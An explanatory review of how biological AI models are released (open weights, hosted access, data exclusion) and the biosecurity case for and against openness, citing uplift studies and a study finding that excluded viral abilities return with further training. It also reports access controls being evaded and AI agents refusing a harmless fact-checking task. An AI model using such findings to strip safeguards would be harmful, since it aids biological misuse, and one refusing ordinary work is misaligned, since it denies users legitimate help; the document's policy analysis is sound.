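# Open publication and managed access in biological AI, and how commercial incentives shape what developers disclose

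## What is released when a biological AI model is published

A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Researchers use these models to predict a protein's shape, estimate a mutation's effects, or propose molecules that might become medicines. Some could also help a person cause harm, so their developers have to decide what to publish, what to withhold and who gets access.

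A published biological AI model may consist of a paper, a program, a dataset, a file of the model's parameters or a website that takes requests. Developers combine these parts in many ways, so they seldom face a simple choice between releasing a model and withholding it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. The analysts who made the count examined 57 state-of-the-art tools in detail and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. That figure alone does not show whether an outsider could run any of them, because one open component may be the whole working model or only a fraction of it.

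### Biological models, general-purpose models and agents

In May 2026 the nonprofit research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMC, a biological AI model that it had trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences from across the tree of life. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESMC was trained to predict which amino acids appear in natural chains. Evolution tends to keep proteins that work, so a model that predicts well has learned patterns in how proteins fold and function. Biohub's researchers used a companion model, ESMFold2, to create small proteins designed to bind five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the compact designs bound their target in the laboratory, depending on the target.

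A general-purpose model is a large language model that is trained on broad text and other data and can also answer biology questions. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives a harmless example. The company gave its model Claude Opus 5 a short plain-language request and the raw instrument files from a laboratory's routine quality check. Claude calculated that the sample was 96.4% pure, compared with the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%.

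People address a general-purpose model in words, so its developer can train it to decline some requests. A biological model takes in sequences and structures, and as Chan and colleagues point out, it does not represent what the user intends and cannot refuse. Safety therefore depends mostly on controls around the model, especially controls on who receives it and in what form.

The two kinds are becoming harder to distinguish. OpenAI sells *GPT-Rosalind*, a language model built for the life sciences that connects to scientific tools and datasets. In November 2026, the company published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reports that its general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences through reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

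Language models can also operate biological models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes an agent in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) as a general-purpose model with planning, memory and the ability to run other software. Many biological models require skills that an agent can supply: choosing the right tool, working at a command line, preparing inputs, writing scripts and reading technical output.

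How well agents do this depends heavily on the set-up. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven language models. Many scored at or near 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a research scenario. In one hands-on task, the agents had to use ESM3, a protein-design model, to redesign green fluorescent protein, a glowing protein used as a laboratory marker. They could do it, but most failed on some attempts, often because they mishandled data or made errors while working unattended.

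Anthropic's results in August 2026 were much stronger. Claude ran publicly available protein-design and folding models by itself, in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, and outside laboratories confirmed binding proteins for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22.6% and 35.1% of the designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. But Claude had a detailed expert prompt and thousands of hours of processor time, so the experiment does not show what a novice with a laptop would get. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, Teneggi (2026) likewise found that prompting alone often failed to get a language model to issue usable commands to Rosetta, a long-established design program. The agent matched specialised models and human experts once it had a structured environment.

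### The parts of a release

The table sets out what each part of a release gives to the person who receives it, and what control the developer keeps.

| Part | What a recipient can do | What the developer can still see or stop | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Judge the method and results; try to rebuild the model | Nothing | No |
| Code | Inspect and reuse the method; train a model, given data and computing power | Nothing, once people have copies | No |
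| Training data | Study the data; train other models on them | Who received them, if users must register | No, once people have copies |
| Weights, with the code | Run the full model, change it and pass it on | Who downloaded them, if users must register, but not what they do | No |
| Hosted access | Send inputs and receive outputs; sometimes adapt the model | Every request; the developer can block requests or users | Yes, except for outputs already delivered |

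A paper usually describes how the developers built the model and how well it performed. Publishing only a paper discloses the least, but a skilled team can still work from it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from published material.

The code contains the model's architecture and algorithms, but the model makes no useful predictions until someone trains it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the nonprofit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the code captures the developers' technical innovations and may be enough for others to judge their contribution to the field.

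Training turns code and data into a model. The model starts with arbitrary numbers. The program feeds it a batch of sequences, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the numbers to reduce that error, and repeats this across the dataset. The final numbers are the weights. Anyone who has the code and data and can pay for the large amount of computation can therefore produce their own weights. These will not be identical to the developer's, but Carter and Butchello expect a technically competent user to reach equivalent performance.

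Withholding a model's weights while publishing its code and training data protects the model only from people who lack the computing power to retrain it. Carter and Butchello consider this an effective form of control where training costs are prohibitive. It is less effective against well-funded groups, and becomes less effective against everyone as computing gets cheaper. Restricting the training data gives developers another form of control, because whoever controls access to the data controls who can rebuild the model. One of the report's interviewees described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of their training data.

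The weights and code together are the working model. A recipient can skip the training, run the model on private machines, fine-tune it (train it further on new data), remove safeguards that the developer built in, and give copies to others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight release, in which anyone can download the weights, irreversible because the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use. Chan and colleagues observe that developers can monitor use, revoke access and screen outputs only while they control the deployment. They add that developers often settle on a form of release by default, without deliberately assessing the risk.

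A licence can forbid some uses, but the developer has to learn of a breach before acting on it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence, and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public. One alleged case is weak evidence of how often users break licences, but enforcement is difficult regardless because developers cannot monitor what users do on private computers.

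With hosted access, people use the model through the developer's own servers, either in an app or through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The weights never leave the server. The developer can count requests, screen them, refuse some and suspend a user, and a few interfaces allow fine-tuning under the same controls. The developer can also end access altogether. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Meta withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model, within three days, after critics pointed to risks such as disinformation. Hosting allows the developer to oversee use but doesn't ensure that it will, and Carter and Butchello describe many methods of monitoring biological tools as underdeveloped.

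Developers often mix these forms for a single model. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, on its servers, but gives the weights only to people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offered ESM3 through an API and released a smaller version openly for academic research. Developers can also let approved researchers work with the full weights in a protected computing environment without being able to download them. This is closer to having a download than an ordinary API is, and the developer can still end the researchers' access.

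### Why scientists expect openness, and what dual-use means

Life scientists consider sharing part of good research practice because it lets reviewers test an author's claims, other laboratories reproduce the results, and later teams build on them. According to Carter and Butchello, most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make data and tools openly available. Several developers whom Carter and Butchello interviewed had negotiated with publishers over which parts they could withhold.

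These purposes require different parts of a release. A reviewer can assess a new modelling technique from the code, but needs the trained model, as weights or through a server, to check the reported predictions. Exact reproduction requires the same version of the model to remain available, which a download guarantees but a hosted service does not. Building on earlier work often requires the weights, or at least an interface that permits fine-tuning.

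Anthropic's protein experiment shows how much later work can depend on earlier openness, since Claude designed the proteins using public models that other groups had released. Biohub makes its models free, arguing that open science speeds up discovery.

Some of this work is dual-use, meaning it can serve legitimate purposes or cause harm. A model that predicts how readily a new virus spreads could guide vaccine design, but Carter and Butchello warn that someone could misuse the same insight to help design a more harmful variant. They also stress that many biological tools add little to such risks. Chan and colleagues found no published case of AI designing a novel human pathogen from end to end with experimental confirmation, though they think the barriers are shrinking. People disagree about how far the possibility of misuse justifies restriction.

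Developers have more control over dual-use capabilities in hosted models than in downloadable ones. In August 2026, Anthropic was withholding protein design and other dual-use biology from general access in Claude Fable 5, which it could do because it ran the servers. The specialist design models that Claude had operated in the company's own experiment were already public, so no one can now restrict them in the same way.

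### Open is not the same as usable

A person who downloads a model still has to make it work. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the availability of a model's parts from access to them, and sorts the obstacles to access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (the skill needed to use the software) and utility (whether the model suits the task and is adequately documented). Its example of the hardware barrier is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight language model from Meta. In early 2025, running it locally required at least eight high-end processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Hosted access cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $16 per million of output. Many biological models are small enough, or nearly small enough, to run on a personal computer, and for them skill is often the larger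 obstacle.

Hosting largely removes the need for users to have programming skills or their own computing hardware, because the host runs the model and can replace the command line with a simple form. For this reason, Carter and Butchello see hosting as a way to widen access as well as a safeguard. A model available only through hosting may reach more working scientists than a freely downloadable one.

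A shared platform reaches more users, but interviewees told Carter and Butchello that it would be expensive to set up and maintain, with continuing bills for computing and software. Researchers who rely on a server instead of running a model locally give up the privacy of sensitive data and control over when to change versions, and they can lose the tool suddenly. A simple interface also makes the model easier for people who mean harm to use, which makes the host's oversight more important.

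Agents now also reduce the skill needed to use downloaded models. The results from Lee and colleagues suggest that agents were still unreliable at operating models in their tests, but Anthropic's campaign shows how much a stronger model can do with good instructions and ample computing power. A developer who publishes weights assuming that few people will be able to use them may turn out to be wrong, and cannot then recall the weights.

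## The case for openness and the case for restriction

Most people who argue about the release of biological AI models want something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They disagree about how much benefit and how much danger open release adds compared with hosted access.

### The case for openness

Supporters of openness usually start with medicine. Chan and colleagues recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how well variants would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. When a model is open, many laboratories can do such work at once without asking permission. *Beyond the Binary* cites a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but that figure covers all open science, and there are few studies of open-weight models specifically.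 Supporters of restriction can accept all of this and still argue that a vaccine team doesn't always need its own copy of a model to use it.

Having a copy of the weights matters more for outside scrutiny. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that outsiders who hold the weights can check whether a model behaves as its developer claims, and that an API does not give enough access for some research into how models work internally. The framework comes from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open models and so has an interest in the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, also consider weights essential for such research into models' internal workings. But they caution that publishing weights makes scrutiny possible without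 guaranteeing it, and that tracing a model's biases to their origin also requires the training data. A developer could instead give the weights to selected auditors, but it would then be choosing who examines its work.

Openness also helps institutions that can't afford to train a model. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls responsible openness essential for the Global South, along with fair access to computing power and data. A laboratory without the hardware or staff to run a downloaded model may be better off with a hosted tool. But a host can raise its prices or exclude a country, while a laboratory with its own copy can keep using the model whatever the host decides.

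The argument about power is similar. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas users of an open model can decide differently and build competing products. They doubt that openness would do much to reduce concentration in the chip and computing markets. The freedom to decide what behaviour is acceptable also extends to people who want to remove a model's safeguards.

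The last argument for openness is that many releases add little marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what is already available. If a model only repeats what a web search would find, or matches one anyone can download, withholding it loses the benefits and protects almost nobody. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives an example from August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. The match with other open models is the stronger argument for release, because OpenAI could still monitor how people used the closed one.

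This reasoning has a weakness when developers apply it repeatedly, because each release becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer decides. Several releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot, without anyone having assessed the total.

### The case for restriction

One argument for restriction is that an open release cannot be reversed, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. Mistakes are also harder to correct after an open release. Tse and colleagues note that a host can fix a flaw for every user at once, while a fix to an open model reaches only the people who choose to install it. However, waiting may delay treatments, and it adds little safety if another group is about to publish an equivalent model. The value of waiting depends largely on whether anyone uses the time to test the model or strengthen defences.

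The harm from a pandemic could outweigh many years of ordinary scientific benefit, so even a small probability of one deserves attention. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on AI and bioweapons from the research organisation RAND, considers open biological tools and data more worrying than proprietary ones. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, described in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), 70 per cent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

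But a survey measures expectations. Guerra herself told Owens that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, and MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. That is fair, but the absence is not evidence of danger either.

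If hosted access preserves most of the benefits, a modest risk is enough to justify restriction. Guerra proposes tiered systems in which legitimate scientists can still reach the datasets with the most potential for misuse. How much these scientists would lose depends on their work. Hosted access works less well for teams that have confidential data or need to reproduce old results, and Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire their older models. Safeguards can also obstruct harmless work. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes trying to fact-check a literature review with AI agents, a task that nearly every model refused.

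Restriction does not remove all the danger either. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company concluded that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls", though it did not take the cases as a sign of imminent attack.

### Comparing the harm averted with the benefit lost

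Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing marginal risk: identify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily new defences could counter it, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including the one on biosecurity. They acknowledge that their framework cannot settle a release decision, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits.

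A simple comparison can do that. Restriction is the better choice if the harm it averts exceeds the benefit it forgoes:

*m* × *e* × *D* > *B* × (1 − *h*)

Here *m* is the marginal risk, meaning the added probability of a catastrophe if the developer releases the weights. *D* is the damage the catastrophe would do, and *e* is the share of the added risk that restriction removes. *B* is the benefit of open release, and *h* is the share of that benefit that people would still get through hosted access.

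The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that open release adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $5 trillion, which is an expected harm of $50 million. If restriction removes 80% of that harm, it averts $40 million. Suppose also that open release would bring benefits worth $300 million, and that hosted access preserves 90% of them. Restriction then costs $30 million in lost benefits and is narrowly the better choice.

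| Invented case | Harm averted | Benefit lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $40 million | $30 million | Restrict |
| Hosted access preserves only 80% of the benefit | $40 million | $60 million | Release |
| Restriction removes only 50% of the added risk | $25 million | $30 million | Release |
| A similar model is already open, so the added probability is 1 in 1,000,000 | $4 million | $30 million | Release |
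| The added probability is 1 in 10,000 | $400 million | $30 million | Restrict |

Because the starting case is close, changes to several inputs can change the answer. The added probability of catastrophe matters most because it is the hardest to estimate. A developer can ask users what they would lose without the weights, and their answers might be right to within a factor of two or three. Nobody can estimate the chance of a model causing a catastrophe that closely. In this example the answer changes at 7.5 in a million, and reasonable people could hold estimates ten times higher or lower.

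The added probability can also change after release. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents to coordinate biological tools across whole workflows, which could make a tool more dangerous than it was when it was released. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the calculation every year and change its decision, but a developer that publishes weights makes the calculation only once, so it has to allow for agents that do not yet exist. Tse and colleagues want developers to set more cautious capability thresholds for open weights because open models largely lack the safeguards that reduce the risk from hosted models.

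### The unilateralist's curse

The comparison so far has involved one developer, but several groups may be able to build and release similar models, and one release is enough to make the capability public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any member of a group can act for everyone. They assume that all members want only the common good and are not biased towards acting, but that each estimates imperfectly whether the action would help. The member with the most optimistic estimate acts, so harmful actions happen more often than they would if the decision were based on the average estimate.

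If *n* groups decide independently, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly releasing a harmful model, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release a harmful model, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

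The formula assumes that the groups make unrelated mistakes, but real developers read the same papers, run the same tests and consult many of the same experts. If their errors matched perfectly, all ten would release or none would, and the chance of a wrongful release would fall back to 10%. If their errors overlapped partly, the chance would be between 10% and the formula's result. One group's caution may also persuade the rest, or its release may convince them that they have nothing left to protect. Competition can change their willingness to release as well.

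A group that knows it is in this position can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, the true value of an action and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, but with two decision-makers each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Groups can also pool their information, although sharing a hazardous finding may itself be dangerous. Another option is to agree to accept a joint decision, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar the following year produced guidelines. In simulations by Bostrom and colleagues, majority voting came close to the best achievable result.

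The same mathematics applies to vetoes. Suppose a beneficial model needs approval from ten bodies, such as a funder, a university and a government reviewer, and each wrongly refuses 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. Requiring everyone's consent will therefore block too many useful models, just as letting anyone release will let through too many harmful ones. The curse is a reason to decide jointly, but only sometimes a reason to restrict.

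Some critics doubt that independent action is much of a problem. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and whistleblowers have often been responsible for progress, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, weakly regulated fields and rare but extreme harms. Open release of a powerful biological model fits that description fairly well, since people can use a downloaded model without anything like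 a clinical trial first.

### What is known about the added risk

Uplift is how much better people perform with AI than with a baseline such as the internet alone. Most uplift studies have tested general-purpose models. Chan and colleagues summarise two early ones. An OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a slight, statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such studies were small and dated quickly. It also cites a newer study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

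Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the most informative test of hands-on work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a set of tasks modelling the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use leading language models as well. The models' safety classifiers (systems that flag or block risky requests) were switched off. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

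AI may still have helped. People with AI generally got further through the individual steps, and after combining data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success. Too few people finished for the trial to narrow that range.

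Researchers disagree about why the models helped so little. A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that wrong advice from the models explained part of the failure. Models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that took part in the reanalysis, argue that inexperience is a weak defence. Neither piece shows that novices with current models would succeed, but together they make the 2025 trial a poor reason to feel reassured about today's models.

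AI appears to help more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), cited by Chan and colleagues, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity-relevant digital tasks as novices with only the internet. The groups were small, with ten people from outside science and engineering and 47 with a technical background who could program.

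Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks, give more dramatic results. Bengio and colleagues report that one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Such scores are difficult to translate into risk. Hong's team chose models that scored well on relevant biology benchmarks, yet those models made little measurable difference to how many novices finished.

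*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI's review of tests from eight AI developers, finds that models soon score too high on public benchmarks for the tests to distinguish between them. It adds that even tests of practical skill nearly always miss many complications of real work. But in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. This suggests that the models are improving in ways that could matter, but it doesn't show how much more likely an attack becomes.

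Developers are trying tests that resemble laboratory work more closely. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow using harmless organisms. A simulation can test how well a model plans and corrects errors, but not whether a person in a laboratory could follow the plan.

The evidence for biological models is even thinner. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those as fully open source. If these are the 57 tools that Chan and colleagues describe, the percentages correspond to about 13 tools, eight of them fully open. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. These figures describe what the tools can do and who can get them, but they don't measure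 the probability of harm.

The comparison between open and hosted access is also largely untested. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the extra risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear. The trials described here mostly measured what novices could do with general-purpose models. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a protein or genome model also needs to know what trained biologists could do with that model, and for now must rely largely on expert judgement.

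## Open weights with hazardous data left out

Most developers of biological AI models share some of their work freely, and very few add safeguards. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a database of 1,196 AI models for biology that had come out since September 2024. Developers had released the code for running the model in about 58% of cases, the training data in 46%, the training code in 28% and the weights in about 23%. Only 3.8% were available solely through an API.

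There is little evidence that developers withheld the other 77% of weights for safety. Epoch AI counts access restrictions as safeguards, yet it found documented safeguards of any kind for only 1.4% of the biological models that were not language models, compared with 95% of frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Universities produce most published biological models, and a small laboratory may have more ordinary reasons for not posting its weights, such as the work of documenting and maintaining them.

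That 1.4% amounts to about 17 models. By Epoch AI's percentages, developers filtered hazardous material out of the training data for roughly six of them and added safety measures after training to about eleven. Only about one screened requests or answers while running, the method that nearly all frontier language models with safeguards use. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment from before release, and frontier language models accounted for 60% of those.

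Language models did most of the cataloguing, while Epoch AI's staff reviewed 72 notable models in full and checked every entry that reported a safeguard. Those checks would catch a safeguard that the language models had falsely reported but not one they had missed, so the true share could be somewhat higher. Epoch AI had little insight into what drug and biotechnology companies build for their own use. It did not test whether any of the safeguards worked, and it warns against treating their presence as evidence that nobody could misuse a model.

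The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index in September 2025. It covers fewer tools in more depth. *Global Risk Index*, a RAND Europe presentation (Zakaria, 2026), reports that the analysts found 1,131 tools and assessed 57 of them closely. They recommended action on nearly a quarter of the 57, and most of the tools in that group were open source. These results match the analysis that Bengio and colleagues cite. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* adds that another 15 tools warranted a case-by-case follow-up.

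The index and Epoch AI define openness differently, so comparing them cannot show whether riskier tools are more open than the rest. But the potential for misuse had not kept most of the riskiest tools closed.

Both organisations restrict part of their own findings. Epoch AI publishes its database without the information on safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request. RAND is building an observatory to keep the index up to date. It plans to publish summaries on a public website and share the detailed assessments only with trusted government audiences.

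### How data exclusion works

Data exclusion is a compromise between publishing a model's full weights and keeping them private. The developer removes hazardous data before training, trains the model on the rest, and publishes the weights. A protein model that was not trained on a certain group of proteins can only apply patterns it learned from other groups. Where those patterns carry over poorly, the model performs badly on the excluded proteins, although it may still be excellent at everything else.

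Excluding hazardous data suits open weights better than most safeguards do. A developer can keep a safety classifier in place only on its own servers, and a protein model cannot refuse requests. Excluding data leaves a gap in what the model learns, and every downloaded copy has the same gap. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes strict filtering as one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, and adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing their weights.

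Epoch AI thinks that the availability and quality of data limit progress in biological models more than computing power does, so excluding data should have a noticeable effect. A gap in a popular model can also carry over into many later ones. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database were adapted from an existing model, most often from ESM-2, a family of open protein models from Meta.

The developer has to decide in advance which material is hazardous, and a vaccine researcher may need that same material. Excluding too much removes useful abilities from the model, while excluding too little leaves some of the dangerous ones.

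### Evo 2 and ESM3

Evo 2, a DNA model, is the clearest example of a developer publishing almost everything except the hazardous data. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, developed it with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. According to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the team trained it on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, from over 128,000 genomes. In tests on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 was more than 90% accurate at distinguishing harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. It can also propose new genomes as long as those of simple bacteria.

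In February 2025 the team released Evo 2's weights, its training data, and the code for training and running it. The team also put up a website where scientists could use the model without installing anything. It had left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, citing potential ethical and safety risks. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the excluded class more exactly as the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Those genomes were also missing from the published training data, so releasing it did not undo the exclusion.

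In its announcement, the Arc Institute described the exclusion and also said that the team had made sure Evo 2 would give no productive answers about these pathogens. That is a strong assurance for a model that anyone can download and change. It is also hard to evaluate because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed if the team had left the data in.

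EvolutionaryScale left hazardous data out of its protein-design model, ESM3, and offered hosted access to it. The company built the model in three sizes, the largest with 98 billion parameters, according to Biohub's *ESM3*. When the model was released in 2024, anyone could download a small open version for non-commercial use, a limited group could try an API, and selected customers would soon get the full family of models through an NVIDIA service, according to NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design*.

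For the open version of ESM3, EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do. The company said it did this for safety. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the team's statement that experts had tested the open version and judged that the benefits of releasing it outweighed the risks. Maiwald and colleagues cite the ESM3 developers' finding that the exclusion made the open version substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but little worse for other proteins.

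EvolutionaryScale has since moved the open version to the less restrictive MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. A developer can loosen either the licence or the data exclusions without changing the other.

The Arc Institute gave everyone the same model, while EvolutionaryScale gave the public a smaller, filtered version and kept its strongest models on servers, where it could still supervise their use and charge for it. ESM3 is therefore a weaker precedent than the Arc Institute's model for the idea that excluding data is enough to make a leading model safe to publish, because EvolutionaryScale never published its leading model.

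### The AI Security Institute's study

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported the first study to measure how well data exclusion withstands tampering in biological models by comparing them with otherwise identical models trained on all the data. The team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and other organisations. They examined whether exclusion weakens a model in the intended areas, whether it leaves other abilities intact, and whether the weakness lasts.

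The team trained protein models from scratch, using the design of ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, it trained one model on the full dataset and others on filtered versions. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The team trained every model for the same number of steps, so differences between models of the same size should come mainly from the data.

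The researchers then tested the models on viral and non-viral proteins in three ways. They had the models fill in hidden amino acids. They also had them predict how mutations change a protein, and checked those predictions against laboratory measurements. Finally, they examined whether a model's internal workings revealed which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

| Task | Effect of exclusion on viral proteins | Effect on other proteins |
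|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden amino acids | Worse at every model size | Practically none |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | Clearly worse only in the two largest models | Practically none |
| Predicting which distant parts touch | Worse from 150 million parameters upwards | Slightly better at three of the five sizes |

Exclusion had a larger effect on bigger models. Models usually get better at predicting mutations as they grow, but the filtered ones achieved only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins, compared with 99% on other proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain (the plausible range is 13% to 60%), but even 60% is well below 99%. If the trend continues, exclusion would have the largest effect on the models whose release worries people most, which are the largest ones. However, the team did not test any model above 3 billion parameters, and Evo 2 has 40 billion and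 a different design.

The study's strongest results are on selectivity. A developer can leave out viral data with almost no loss in research on human, plant or bacterial proteins. When the team removed only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that developers can target an exclusion fairly narrowly. But a narrow exclusion offers little protection against any hazard that its designers failed to include. Losses also varied considerably around the average, with performance falling sharply on some viral families and hardly at all on others.

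Further training can restore the abilities lost through data exclusion, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that exclusion is not a robust safeguard by itself. They think it might be more robust in much larger models, but this remains untested.

Earlier research on language models had seemed more promising. In August 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) described a joint study with the AI Security Institute and the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI of a language model whose developers had filtered out dangerous knowledge. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald and colleagues agree that strict filtering has resisted tampering better than any other safeguard for open weights so far, but they do not regard it as secure in language models either. Because the study tested a language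 model, it also gives developers of protein models little reassurance.

The team trained only one model for each combination of size and dataset, so chance may account for some of the differences between sizes. ESM-2 is also relatively poor at viral tasks, and excluding data might reduce a stronger design's performance more. The team stopped training earlier than ESM-2's original developers did, while the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing, so the study may understate the effect of exclusion in a fully trained model.

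A larger uncertainty is how the test scores relate to danger. The tests measured how well models predict the properties of viral proteins, and no benchmark yet converts such scores into a probability of harm. A filtered model could score much worse and be only slightly safer, or score slightly worse and be much safer.

Maiwald and colleagues regarded their conclusion as a possible information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. They published it because they thought it showed the need for other safeguards, such as controls on access to models or data. But they withheld the model weights, the filtered and removed data, and the code for further training.

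### When data exclusion justifies open release

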